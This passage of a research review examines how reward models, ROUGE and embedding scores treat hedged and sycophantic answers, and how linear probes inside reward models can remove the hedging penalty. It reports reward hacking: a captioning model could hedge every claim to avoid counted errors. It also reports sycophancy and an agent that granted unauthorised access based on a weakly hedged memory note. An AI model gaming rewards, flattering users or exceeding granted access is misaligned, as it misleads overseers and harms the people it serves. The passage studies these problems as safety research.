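Fein and colleagues also ran the most direct test of hedging, using the same five reward models and four question sets as in their test of agreement. They compared the scores for an option introduced by "The answer is" and the same option introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sound reward model would score an unhedged wrong answer below a hedged answer, whether the hedged answer was right or wrong.

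| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats flat wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats flat wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% to 23.9% | 46.7% to 62.8% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% to 10.0% | 26.5% to 66.8% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% to 10.3% | 24.4% to 31.7% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% to 62.6% | 35.1% to 77.7% | 22.6 points |
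| DeBERTa | 26.7% to 38.9% | 32.0% to 46.0% | 9.4 points |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the four question sets. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the reward model more often scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged one, usually by a wide margin. The exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of general questions, where the hedged version scored higher 62.6% of the time. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher in less than 1% of comparisons.

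Hedging the right answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The paper's text gives this as 22.6%, but the figures for each model are in points.) In more than half of the combinations, the hedged right answer lost to the unhedged wrong one most of the time. Training on these scores would favour confident wrong answers over hedged right ones.

If reward models penalise hedging because a good assistant should know the answer, the penalty should shrink on questions that the reward model itself gets wrong. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether each reward model ranked the right answer first when nothing was hedged, then compared its scores for flat and hedged versions of the right answer. Averaged over the four question sets, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the flat version higher about 97% of the time on questions it got right and 92% on questions it got wrong. The other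 Skywork models changed by 4 and 8 points. DeBERTa's rate dropped from 70% to 54%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 95% to 74%, mostly because of PlausibleQA. The best models on the public leaderboard thus penalised hedging almost as often on questions they got wrong as on questions they got right.

Zhou and colleagues had tested the same reward model, DeBERTa, with very different results. The responses in their test contained no answer, and DeBERTa's rewards implied that a hedged opening would almost never win. When the responses included an answer, the hedged version of a wrong answer won between a quarter and two fifths of the time, and DeBERTa had the mildest penalty for hedging of the five models. Most of the large gap in the earlier test probably came from the missing answers or from the stronger phrases in the list, such as "I'm confused, maybe it's".

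Length may explain some of the difference between DeBERTa and the newer models, because the hedge adds seven words. DeBERTa did no better than chance at picking correct over incorrect mathematics solutions, but it picked the correct ones 83.7% of the time when Fein and colleagues padded them, so it rewards length. The newer models became less accurate with the padding, and AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. A reward model that penalises extra words will mark down a hedge partly for its length. But the padded solutions ran to nearly 500 words, and seven words seem unlikely to lower accuracy by 20 or 30 points. Adding a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Thanks for asking. From the options given", would show how much of the drop is due to length.

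The test uses only one phrase, a rather heavy one that expresses doubt twice, and it leaves out hedges in the middle of a long answer. Fein and colleagues removed much of the penalty by altering the models' internal activations, which suggests that the models represent this phrase in a fairly simple way, but this might not hold for other hedges.

### Hedging to game the reward

There is good reason to penalise some hedges, because if a grader counts only false statements, an assistant can avoid every penalty by never committing to an answer.

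*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with this problem in image captioning. A captioning model describes an image, and a multimodal judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the description with a reference caption. The judge lists the points on which they differ, checks each one against the image and records the captioning model's errors. In one version of the reward, a caption starts from 1 and loses a share for every error:

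R = 1 − E / (W · D)

Here D is the number of differences, E is the severity-weighted total of errors, and W is the weight of the most severe kind of error. If there are ten differences and the caption makes three of the most severe errors, it scores 0.7. If the judge never counted a hedged claim as an error, the model could score 1 by writing "possibly" before all ten claims.

The judge's instructions call hedging a common form of reward hacking and count it as an error when the image clearly supports a definite claim. On top of this, the system discounts captions that hedge repeatedly:

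R ← R · exp(−c · max(0, n_amb − n_free))

n_amb is the number of ambiguous phrases, such as "might be" or "A or B", n_free is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and c sets how steep the discount is. With an invented c of 0.1 and an allowance of two, hedging all ten claims would reduce the reward from 1 to 0.45. Hedging only the three doubtful claims would give 0.90, which is still better than the 0.7 for stating them flatly. A discount of this kind can therefore leave room for hedges in the right places, as long as the allowance is generous enough.

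The paper says only that a model may hedge to reduce its errors, but it does measure another way of avoiding them. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, the captioning model learned to write much shorter captions, which made fewer false claims but left out more of what was in the image. When the judge had no reference caption, the average score on a public captioning benchmark fell from 69.5 to 65.8. Hedging could also reduce false claims, without shortening the text.

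The discount counts hedging phrases, so it treats warranted and evasive hedges alike. Hedging about whether a blurred sign says "Bar" or "Bank" uses up the allowance just as hedging about a clear sign does. This matters less in captioning than it would elsewhere, since the judge can check the image to see whether the evidence was clear. A reward model scoring an answer about someone's chest pain has no comparable evidence to check.

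### Hedges in the right place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a study of 210 people, shows that whether a hedge helps a reader depends on where it appears. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the model has chosen. Participants read the conversation up to one of the model's moves, judged whether it had chosen correctly, and said whether they would accept the move or step in.

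Each participant saw one version of the messages. In the original version, the model often just repeated the person's description. Another version added a precise description of the piece the model had actually taken. Two more versions added an expression of doubt to some of these descriptions. In the version with targeted hedges, the researchers used the correct answers to add doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. In the version with self-placed hedges, they added doubt whenever the spread of the model's stated beliefs about the pieces exceeded a fixed threshold.

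| Messages | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| With a description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description and targeted hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description and self-placed hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped, and targeted hedges helped much more, cutting acceptance of wrong moves from 57.1% to 36.4%. Only about half of the wrong moves had a hedge. If participants still accepted the unhedged ones 57.1% of the time, they accepted the hedged ones only about 16% of the time.

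The self-placed hedges did little to stop people accepting wrong moves and made them reject many correct ones. About 36% of the model's moves were correct. At that rate, a participant would make the right decision about 56% of the time with descriptions alone, 67% with targeted hedges and 54% with self-placed ones. The two hedged versions used the same wording, and participants rated the model as sounding about equally unsure in both, but the versions differed in whether the hedges fell on the wrong moves.

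On the moves used in the study, the model's beliefs separated correct from wrong choices no better than chance. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a rule that hedged whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of wrong moves, but it would also have hedged 41% to 48% of correct ones. Part of the reason is that similar pieces confuse the models without making them less sure. When Poelitz and colleagues added look-alikes to the board, the error rate rose sharply while the stated uncertainty barely changed, because the models often moved their confidence to the wrong piece.

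The study is limited because participants judged recorded moves instead of working with the model, and because only wrong moves carried targeted hedges. A targeted hedge therefore always marked a mistake, which no real assistant can guarantee. Still, the comparison suggests problems with both rewarding and penalising hedges in general. Rewarding them would encourage the self-placed kind, which made people's decisions slightly worse. Penalising them, as most of the reward models above do, would also remove the targeted kind, which was the most useful message in the table. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing which answers are wrong. For questions with an answer key, developers can use the key to score a hedged mistake above an unhedged one.

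If a reward has to err, the direction matters, because needless hedging did less lasting damage than confident mistakes in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI agent, learning after each round whether they had been right to rely on it. During the first 20 rounds, the agent gave one group five wrong answers with strengtheners and another group five right answers with hedges. Its wording was reliable for both groups in the remaining rounds. The group that had seen needless hedges recovered almost completely, scoring 98% in those rounds. The group that had seen confident mistakes scored 86% and also began to trust some hedged answers, all of which were wrong. Users of a chat assistant seldom learn the right answer straight afterwards, so they may be slower to recover from either kind of error.

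## Why do word-overlap and embedding scores misjudge these answers?

Word-overlap and embedding scores measure how similar two texts are, and a false answer can resemble a correct answer more than another correct answer does. Developers use these scores because they need little compute and no human reader. They may grade an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, filter training data by its similarity to known bad examples, or search a large collection for the texts most similar to a given one. These uses work for sycophancy and hedging only if agreeing, correcting or expressing doubt noticeably changes the similarity score.

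### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores that researchers developed for evaluating summaries. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the single words (unigrams) that an answer shares with a reference. Dividing this count by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

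F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The table scores six answers against the nine-word reference "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon".

| Answer | True? | Unigram F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Great Wall is probably not visible from the Moon." | Yes | 0.95 |
| "The Great Wall is definitely not visible from the Moon." | Yes | 0.95 |
| "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon." | No | 0.94 |
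| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon." | No | 0.75 |
| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." | Yes | 0.72 |
| "Astronauts on the lunar surface cannot see it." | Yes | 0.12 |

The false answer in the third row shares all eight of its words with the reference, so it scores 16/17, or 0.94. The last answer also has eight words but shares only "the", so it scores 2/17, or 0.12. "Probably" and "definitely" get the same score because each adds one unmatched word. The longer hedge lowers the score by about 0.2, mostly because it adds length. The hedged wrong answer scores higher than the hedged right one because the "not" in "not entirely sure" matches the "not" in the reference.

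Counting longer word sequences doesn't solve the problem. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, scores the false answer 0.80 and the answer about astronauts 0. More reference answers would help with paraphrases, but a reference such as "Astronauts on the Moon cannot see it" would also raise the score of the opposite claim, "Astronauts on the Moon can see it".

These errors have affected published results. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined methods for detecting hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Many researchers had tested these detectors by using word overlap to decide which answers were wrong. When the study instead used a language-model judge that had been checked against human judgments, the measured performance of every method dropped steeply. Answer length alone could match some of the complex detectors.

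Length may have done so well partly because F1 penalizes extra words. If the reference is just "Canberra", the reply "It's Canberra" scores 0.67, while "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra" scores 0.20. With a pass mark of 0.5, the hedged reply counts as wrong. A researcher who used these grades to test calibrated hedging would find that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, even if both were equally accurate.

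### Comparing embeddings

Embedding scores are meant to recognise that "lunar surface" and "Moon" are related. An encoder, a model that turns text into an embedding, converts each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

BERTScore applies the same measure to individual words. It embeds each word in context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. This should raise the score of the answer about astronauts. But every word in the false answer still has a close match in the reference, and "not" is the only word in the reference without an obvious match in the answer.

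*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) measured how hedges affect cosine similarity, in a study of AI agents that store notes from conversations and retrieve them later. It compared the sentence "Alice's clearance is admin" with other sentences using BGE-small, a public encoder that can handle search in such an agent's memory.

| Sentence compared with the confident claim | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
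| The claim attributed to someone | 0.95 |
| The claim with "might" | 0.92 |
| The claim with "reportedly" | 0.92 |
| The claim with "probably" | 0.91 |
| A paraphrase, equally confident | 0.90 |
| The claim with "rumor has it" | 0.87 |
| A different fact (Alice is a viewer) | 0.86 |
| A negation (Alice is not an admin) | 0.78 |
| The claim with "but never verified" | 0.73 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.52 |

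No threshold on this scale separates confident claims from hedged ones, since any threshold low enough to include the paraphrase also includes the sentences with "probably", "might" and "reportedly". The scores also rank the sentences poorly by meaning. The sentence that gives Alice a different clearance contradicts the claim but scores higher than the one with "never verified", which only questions it.

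Some wording changes that barely affect cosine similarity can change what a reader does. Kwon gave the same claims to agents deciding whether to grant access to Alice, whose true clearance was only viewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted no unauthorised requests when the note contained "probably", but when it contained "reportedly", the model granted as many as it did for the confident claim. The two hedged notes had cosine similarities of 0.91 and 0.92 to the confident claim.

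Kwon studied memory retrieval with one small encoder and short sentences about clearance levels, so applying these figures to preference data is an inference. The answers in a preference pair are longer and usually differ in many ways at once. Cosine similarity may therefore vary more between them, but most of that variation could come from differences other than agreement or doubt.

### Why opposite claims end up close together

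Encoders learn what words mean largely from the words around them, an approach that linguists trace to the "distributional hypothesis". Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* that an encoder therefore gives "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" similar embeddings, because the two sentences occur in much the same contexts. Hedged sentences have the same problem, because people discuss what is probably true in the same terms as what is true.

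Embedding scores can rate a sentence that denies a claim as more similar to it than a sentence that agrees. Truong and colleagues compared several sentences with "Global warming is real" using MPNet, a widely used encoder. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78.

Later training often reinforces this, since developers train and test most encoders on tasks such as search, where a text on the right topic is usually a good result. Someone who searches for "Great Wall visible from the Moon" should find pages that debunk the idea, so placing the claim close to its denial is useful for search. This is a problem only when researchers treat closeness as agreement.

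### The deciding words are few

A single word can decide whether an answer is true or how confident it sounds, but the longer the answer, the smaller that word's share of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence saying that more funding "may be available" for a grants programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" produced a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98, when it should have lowered it. This is one example with one encoder (SONAR), but it covers both changes that matter here, hedge strength and negation.

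*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) ran a similar test, using encoders to compare a public benchmark's sentence about a polar bear study and obesity with a close paraphrase and a negated copy. Most of the general-purpose encoders failed to score the paraphrase much higher than the negated copy, as they should have.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, give a mathematical account of the problem and test it against people's votes. They start with a text a that a person has written, a statement p that the person prefers and a statement n that the person likes less. Cosine similarity ranks the statements correctly if p is closer to a than n is. For embeddings of length 1, the difference splits into two parts:

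cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

Δ_S comes from the part of the embedding that represents opinions and values, and Δ_T comes from everything else, such as topic, wording and style. Cosine similarity adds the two with equal weight. If p expresses the same opinion in different words and n reverses the opinion but keeps the words, Δ_S is positive, Δ_T is negative, and whichever is larger in magnitude determines the ranking. In one example, the original text says something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics. A copy that changed "legal" to "illegal" and reversed the point about religion scored 0.87 against the original, while a text expressing the same opinion in new words scored 0.82.

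To see how much this matters for real preferences, they used 11 datasets of surveys and online discussions in which people had written their own opinions and rated other statements. They then had GPT-4o rewrite real opinions into 875 cases in which wording and opinion conflict, as in the example. The table shows how often cosine similarity ranked the preferred statement first. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column shows the results after they retrained the encoders on similar artificial conflicts.

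| Encoder | Real ratings and votes | Wording and opinion conflict | Same conflicts after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| MPNet | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

On the real data, all four encoders did somewhat better than guessing, and people were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to approve of the statements closest to their own than of the most distant ones. Blair and colleagues conclude that nearly all of this signal comes from people with similar opinions using similar words, since it disappears or reverses when wording and opinion conflict. The 6.3% is a worst case, though, because GPT-4o wrote the conflicting statements to make wording misleading.

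It is unknown how often wording and opinion conflict in preference pairs, but sycophancy may be a difficult case for similarity scores. Assistants often repeat a claim to correct it ("The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon"), but they can agree without mentioning it ("Yes, you're right"). The correction has a unigram F1 of 0.94 against the user's false claim, and the agreement scores 0. A researcher who used overlap with the user's words to detect agreement would wrongly conclude that the correction agrees more.

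### The claim and the truth are missing from the score

Even an encoder that represented opinions perfectly could detect only whether an answer agrees with the user. It would treat agreement with "The Earth orbits the Sun" the same as agreement with the claim about the wall, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had their grader label whether each claim was valid.

Blair and colleagues retrained encoders to place a text near the opinions of people who would endorse it. For a user who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a good encoder of this kind would place the sycophantic answer closest to the user's opinion. That closeness would help detect agreement, but ranking answers by it would reward sycophancy.

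Embeddings can still reveal a lot about preference data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) subtracted the embedding of one answer from that of the other in each preference pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network represents each difference using about four of 32 features. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words, and a logistic regression to estimate how much it affected annotators' choices, holding length constant.

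Across seven datasets, the features predicted annotators' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same task reached 0.766. Two details limit what these results show about sycophancy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. They also found that embedding the prompt together with the answers did not improve the predictions. They suggest that answers often imply the relevant parts of the prompt. This is plausible when the prompt asks for a cheap trip to Rome, but less so when the answer is "Yes, you're right", which could be a reply to any claim.

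One feature covers answers that express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly. In HH-RLHF, these answers had a win rate 14 percentage points lower. This effect is much larger than in the word counts by Zhou and colleagues, where texts with a hedge won about 47% of their comparisons. But the feature combines honest doubt with avoiding the question. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different encoder, the closest matching feature was deflecting the question "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". The analysis shows that crowdworkers disliked non-answers and doubtful answers taken together, but not how they treated a correct answer with a warranted hedge. The researchers warn that a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid any uncertainty.

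### Flipping a label leaves both texts unchanged

Word-overlap and embedding scores computed from the texts alone do not reflect which answer the annotator preferred. Two records can contain the same prompt and the same two answers, with the annotator preferring the correction in one and the agreement in the other. Their scores would be identical, but the records would train a reward model in opposite directions.

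Movva and colleagues changed which answers a reward model preferred by changing only the labels in its training data. Voters on Chatbot Arena tended to prefer answers that complied with harmful requests over answers that refused. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the answers differed most in this way. A reward model trained on the relabeled data chose the safe answer in 46.2% of tests, up from 8.9%. Random guessing would give 25%. Embeddings helped the researchers find these pairs, but they needed the labels to see that voters preferred the unsafe answers, and their own judgment to decide that those votes were wrong.

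One way to combine the label with the embeddings is to subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred one's, which gives a difference that changes sign when the label flips. Another is to compare each pair's label with those of its nearest neighbours. This can catch an isolated mistake, but a systematic bias gives the neighbours the same wrong label, so distances between pairs provide little evidence of the error. A related approach uses a model's internal activations instead of text embeddings, but when Blank and colleagues filtered preference pairs by cosine similarity to a sycophancy direction, removing 60,000 examples did not reduce sycophancy.

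### The information cosine similarity leaves unused

Cosine similarity can miss a hedge even when the embedding clearly encodes it. Kwon trained a linear probe, which looks for a single direction in the embeddings, on the same BGE-small vectors. The probe separated hedged from confident claims with a balanced accuracy of 1.00 when tested on claims about people absent from its training data. Cosine similarity compares whole embeddings, so a large amount of shared content hides a small difference, but the probe can ignore that content.

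The perfect score may not mean that the probe detects doubt in general. Kwon describes holding out people from training but not hedging phrases, so the probe may have learned only to recognise phrases such as "probably" and "rumor has it". A stricter test would train it on some phrases and test it on others.

Blair and colleagues found something similar for opinions. They left the sentence-T5-XL encoder unchanged and used participants' ratings and votes on each topic to learn a linear map. The map keeps the parts of the embedding that predict preferences and discards the rest. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 77.6% on the real data and from 48.3% to 81.1% on the conflicting cases, although the map had not been trained on any such cases. About 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough to match the retrained encoder on the real data. A more flexible nonlinear map did worse, especially on the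 conflicting cases, which suggests that the encoder already represents opinions in a fairly simple form.

When no votes on the topic are available, the alternative is to retrain the encoder. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to move every sentence closer to its hedged versions and further from its negated ones. After training, the similarity to "Global warming is real" was 0.39 for "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.85 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

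After retraining, the average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2. One of them, NevIR, tests whether the encoder can find the right document for both of two search queries that differ by a negation. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The original MPNet scored 8.1%, probably because it tended to rank the same document first for both queries, which always gets one of them wrong. The retrained version scored 40.6%. Llama 3, a much larger language model, scored 74.0% when the researchers asked it which document was more relevant.

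Retraining also lowered the encoder's score on a general set of search tasks from 43.1 to 35.8, although its average over all 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. The drop in search is to be expected, because topic and wording help with search and retraining made the encoder rely on them less. Blair and colleagues had a related concern and stopped their training early, because continuing would have made the encoder treat similar wording as evidence of disagreement.

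For measuring hedging, the larger problem is that Truong and colleagues trained the encoder to treat "I will probably go to school" as a good match for "I will go to school", so that it can tell both from "I will not go to school". This makes sense for handling negation, but it encourages the encoder to ignore the difference between a hedged answer and an unhedged one. Their benchmarks would not reveal this, because none explicitly measures hedging, and one gives hedged sentences the highest similarity rating. When they trained on the hedging examples alone, the average negation score fell slightly, from 32.1 to 30.0.

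Training an encoder to register doubt would require different examples, such as a hedged sentence paired with a differently worded hedge and contrasted with an unhedged copy. The encoder might then separate "I think it's Canberra" from "It's Canberra", but it would treat "I think it's Sydney" the same way, even though Sydney is wrong.

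## Can a linear probe inside a reward model detect hedging and sycophancy?

A linear probe can find hedging inside a reward model, and removing the direction it finds cancels most of the penalty on hedged answers. Results for unwarranted agreement are mixed. One team failed to remove it without also removing warranted agreement, while another successfully used a probe to discourage flattering comments on poems.

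These probes read the activations from which the reward model computes its reward, so researchers can use them to change the reward as well as to detect a property. Kwon's probe, which separated hedged from confident claims, instead read the embeddings of a separate encoder.

### Building a probe and removing its direction

As a reward model reads a prompt and an answer, each layer produces new lists of numbers, called activations. Fein and colleagues took the list h from the last layer, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the text. In many reward models only one step remains, which *HARVE* (2026) writes as r = w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights. The difference-of-means probe is

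p = normalise(mean of h for answers with the property − mean of h for answers without it)

Normalising divides the result by its length, so only its direction matters. For hedging, Fein and colleagues paired a hedged and a flat version of the same answer, using the wordings from their hedging test, so subtracting the averages leaves mainly the effect of the hedge. They used 500 questions from each of three question sets and 1,172 from the fourth, and kept these separate from the test questions.

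The product p · h measures how far an answer's activations point in the probe's direction. To remove the direction, they replaced h with

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

before computing the reward. Setting α to 1 removes the whole component, 0.5 removes half of it, and 1.5 overshoots, leaving half of it with the opposite sign. When the last step is linear, the reward changes by −α(p · h)(w · p). The edit therefore does nothing unless the answer contains some of the property and the reward responds to it.

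Suppose p · h is 3 for a hedged answer and 1 for the same answer stated flatly, and w · p is −2. This direction then lowers the hedged answer's reward by 4 points relative to the flat one. The penalty is 2 points at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 1, and at α = 1.5 it becomes a 2-point bonus.

### What happens to the hedging penalty

Before the edit, the reward models gave hedged answers lower scores almost regardless of whether they could answer the question. The table shows the results at α = 1. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which the model scored the unhedged version of the right answer above the hedged one, averaged over the four question sets.

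| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Flat version wins, questions the model gets right | Flat version wins, questions it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.8 points | 68% | 48% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.8 points | 65% | 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −1.5 points | 63% | 39% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.5 points | 72% | 33% |
| DeBERTa | −3.6 points | 59% | 40% |

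The loss of accuracy, previously 9 to 31 points, almost disappeared. All five models now tended to prefer direct answers on questions they got right and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Hedged wrong answers also usually scored higher than direct wrong answers in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, up from one. However, on school mathematics, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the direct wrong answer on 60.8% of the questions it got wrong.

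The arithmetic suggests why removing one fixed direction makes a preference depend on knowledge. Because p is the average difference between hedged and flat activations, removing it from a model with a linear last step brings the average hedging penalty on the probe's own pairs to exactly zero, leaving only each pair's departure from that average. Suppose hedging lowers a right answer's score by 4 points and a wrong answer's by 2, and the pairs contain equal numbers of each. The removal adds back about 3 points to every hedged answer, so hedging now lowers a right answer's score by 1 point and raises a wrong answer's by 1 point. The 2-point gap between the two cases existed before the removal, but the larger average penalty obscured it.

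The balance therefore also depends on the pairs. If nearly all of them contained right answers, the removal would add back almost 4 points, so hedging would raise the model's scores for wrong answers by nearly 2 points and barely change its scores for right ones. Developers who want a particular threshold for hedging would have to choose the mix of answers, or α, accordingly.

### Side effects

Fein and colleagues checked that removing the hedging direction had not damaged the reward models more generally. They report an average accuracy of 70.1% on RewardBench 2 both before and after the edit, but their figures for individual models average 69.8% afterwards, mainly because DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. Skywork-Qwen-8B rose from 85.4% to 86.0%.

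GPT-5.1 rated expressed uncertainty in the 257 cases on this benchmark where the edit changed which answer a model preferred, as a test of whether a probe built from one phrase affects other kinds of hedging. The newly preferred answers scored 3.29 out of 10, against 2.40 for the answers they replaced. The probe seems to carry over to ordinary text, though the difference is under one point and the edit changed few decisions. The small number of changes also makes the stable accuracy less reassuring.

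No assistant was trained on the corrected hedging reward, so its side effects in training are untested. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) reports that removing one bias can push training towards another that tends to accompany it, and that ranking accuracy can be identical whether or not this happens. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened an assistant's answers as intended but made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Correcting for hedging could also have a side effect, such as longer answers.

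### Stated confidence and the choice of α

The hedging test offers only two wordings, but Fein and colleagues also tried the edit on their test with low, medium and high confidence ratings. They computed the Spearman (rank) correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred for the right answer and whether it could identify that answer without a rating. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation. They built a probe for each confidence level, made the probes' directions perpendicular to avoid removing any overlap twice, and removed those directions at three strengths.

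| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by almost two thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues explain that the confidence direction is mostly bias in a strongly biased model, but also carries useful information about whether the answer is right in a better-calibrated one. Half-strength removal is safer, as it helped two models substantially and harmed none, although another model's gain, from 0.350 to 0.353, is well within the margin of error.

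Someone correcting a new reward model wouldn't know beforehand which case applied, so they would need questions with known answers to tune α. These questions should be separate from the test questions, because choosing α on the test data makes the edit look better than it is.

### Unwarranted agreement resists removal

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues built the probe from prompts in which the user suggests an answer, each paired with one reply that gives the suggested answer and one that gives a different answer. The table compares the reward models before and after the probe's direction was removed, averaged over the four question sets. The first pair of columns covers questions the model had answered correctly without a suggestion, and the second pair covers those it had answered wrongly.

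| Reward model | Adopts a wrong suggestion, before | After | Adopts a right suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |

Unwarranted agreement fell by 2 to 11 points and helpful agreement by 13 to 54. On school mathematics, the edit even made AllenAI-Llama-8B adopt wrong suggestions more often, 88.7% of the time instead of 75.6%.

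Some of the lost helpful agreement was unavoidable. The reward model had already ranked another answer first on these questions, so it would never switch to the user's correct suggestion if it gave the user's opinion no weight. The small drop in unwarranted agreement is harder to excuse, since the edit was meant to reduce it. The probe was also poorly suited to that purpose because its pairs separate agreeing from disagreeing, whether or not the user is right. Even a perfect removal would therefore target agreement in general.

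In an appendix, Fein and colleagues looked for a direction that does take the truth into account. They used iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, removes the direction it relied on, and trains another classifier on what is left. If one direction holds all the information, the second classifier should do no better than guessing.

Hedging came close to this ideal. The first classifier separated hedged from direct answers with an AUC between 0.81 and 1.00, depending on the model, while the second scored 0.52 to 0.56, close to guessing. For sycophancy, the first classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one, and its AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77. The best result came from Skywork-Qwen-8B, which was also best at resisting wrong suggestions while accepting right ones.

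The sycophancy test was harder than the hedging test. The hedging classifier only had to detect a phrase, while the sycophancy classifier had to distinguish between two groups of answers that both repeat the user. A comparable hedging test would separate warranted hedges from unwarranted ones, which could be just as difficult. The appendix therefore shows that these models' last-layer activations don't cleanly separate good agreement from bad, but not that sycophancy is harder to represent than calibrated hedging.

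### Using a probe as a penalty

Two years earlier, Papadatos and Freedman had trained a single-layer classifier on a reward model's activations, using 398 labelled examples, and taken its output before the final sigmoid as a sycophancy score. They then subtracted λ times this score from the reward, a penalty much like the one on agreement that Shapira and colleagues analysed. They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward across several comments on the same poem, which left the original reward with more influence.

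Their first examples were survey questions on which agreeing with the user always counted as sycophantic. Training on these alone taught the probe to penalise any agreement, so they added film reviews whose sentiment the user describes correctly or incorrectly. For these, only repeating an incorrect description counted as sycophantic. The rest of the data was open-ended questions and comments on poems. Probes on the activations from layers 12 to 25 all classified more than 90% of test examples correctly, and the researchers chose layer 16, where accuracy was 94%.

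To test the penalty, they asked the chat model OpenChat-3.5 to comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, then picked the comment with the highest reward out of N, with N up to 32. GPT-4 judged how often each opinion made the comment more positive than one written for a user who gave no opinion. The difference between the two rates is the positivity gap, which would be zero for a model that ignores the user's taste. As N grew, selecting comments with the unmodified reward of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, widened the gap, while selecting with the corrected reward narrowed it.

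The unmodified reward from a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, already narrowed the gap, which doesn't fit the usual account of reward models promoting sycophancy. Adding the penalty narrowed it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may lack the bias because its training preferences came from a language model, or because it was too small to learn it.

### Do the two results conflict?

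Probably not, because the two teams asked their probes to do different jobs.

| | Fein and colleagues | Papadatos and Freedman |
|---|---|---|
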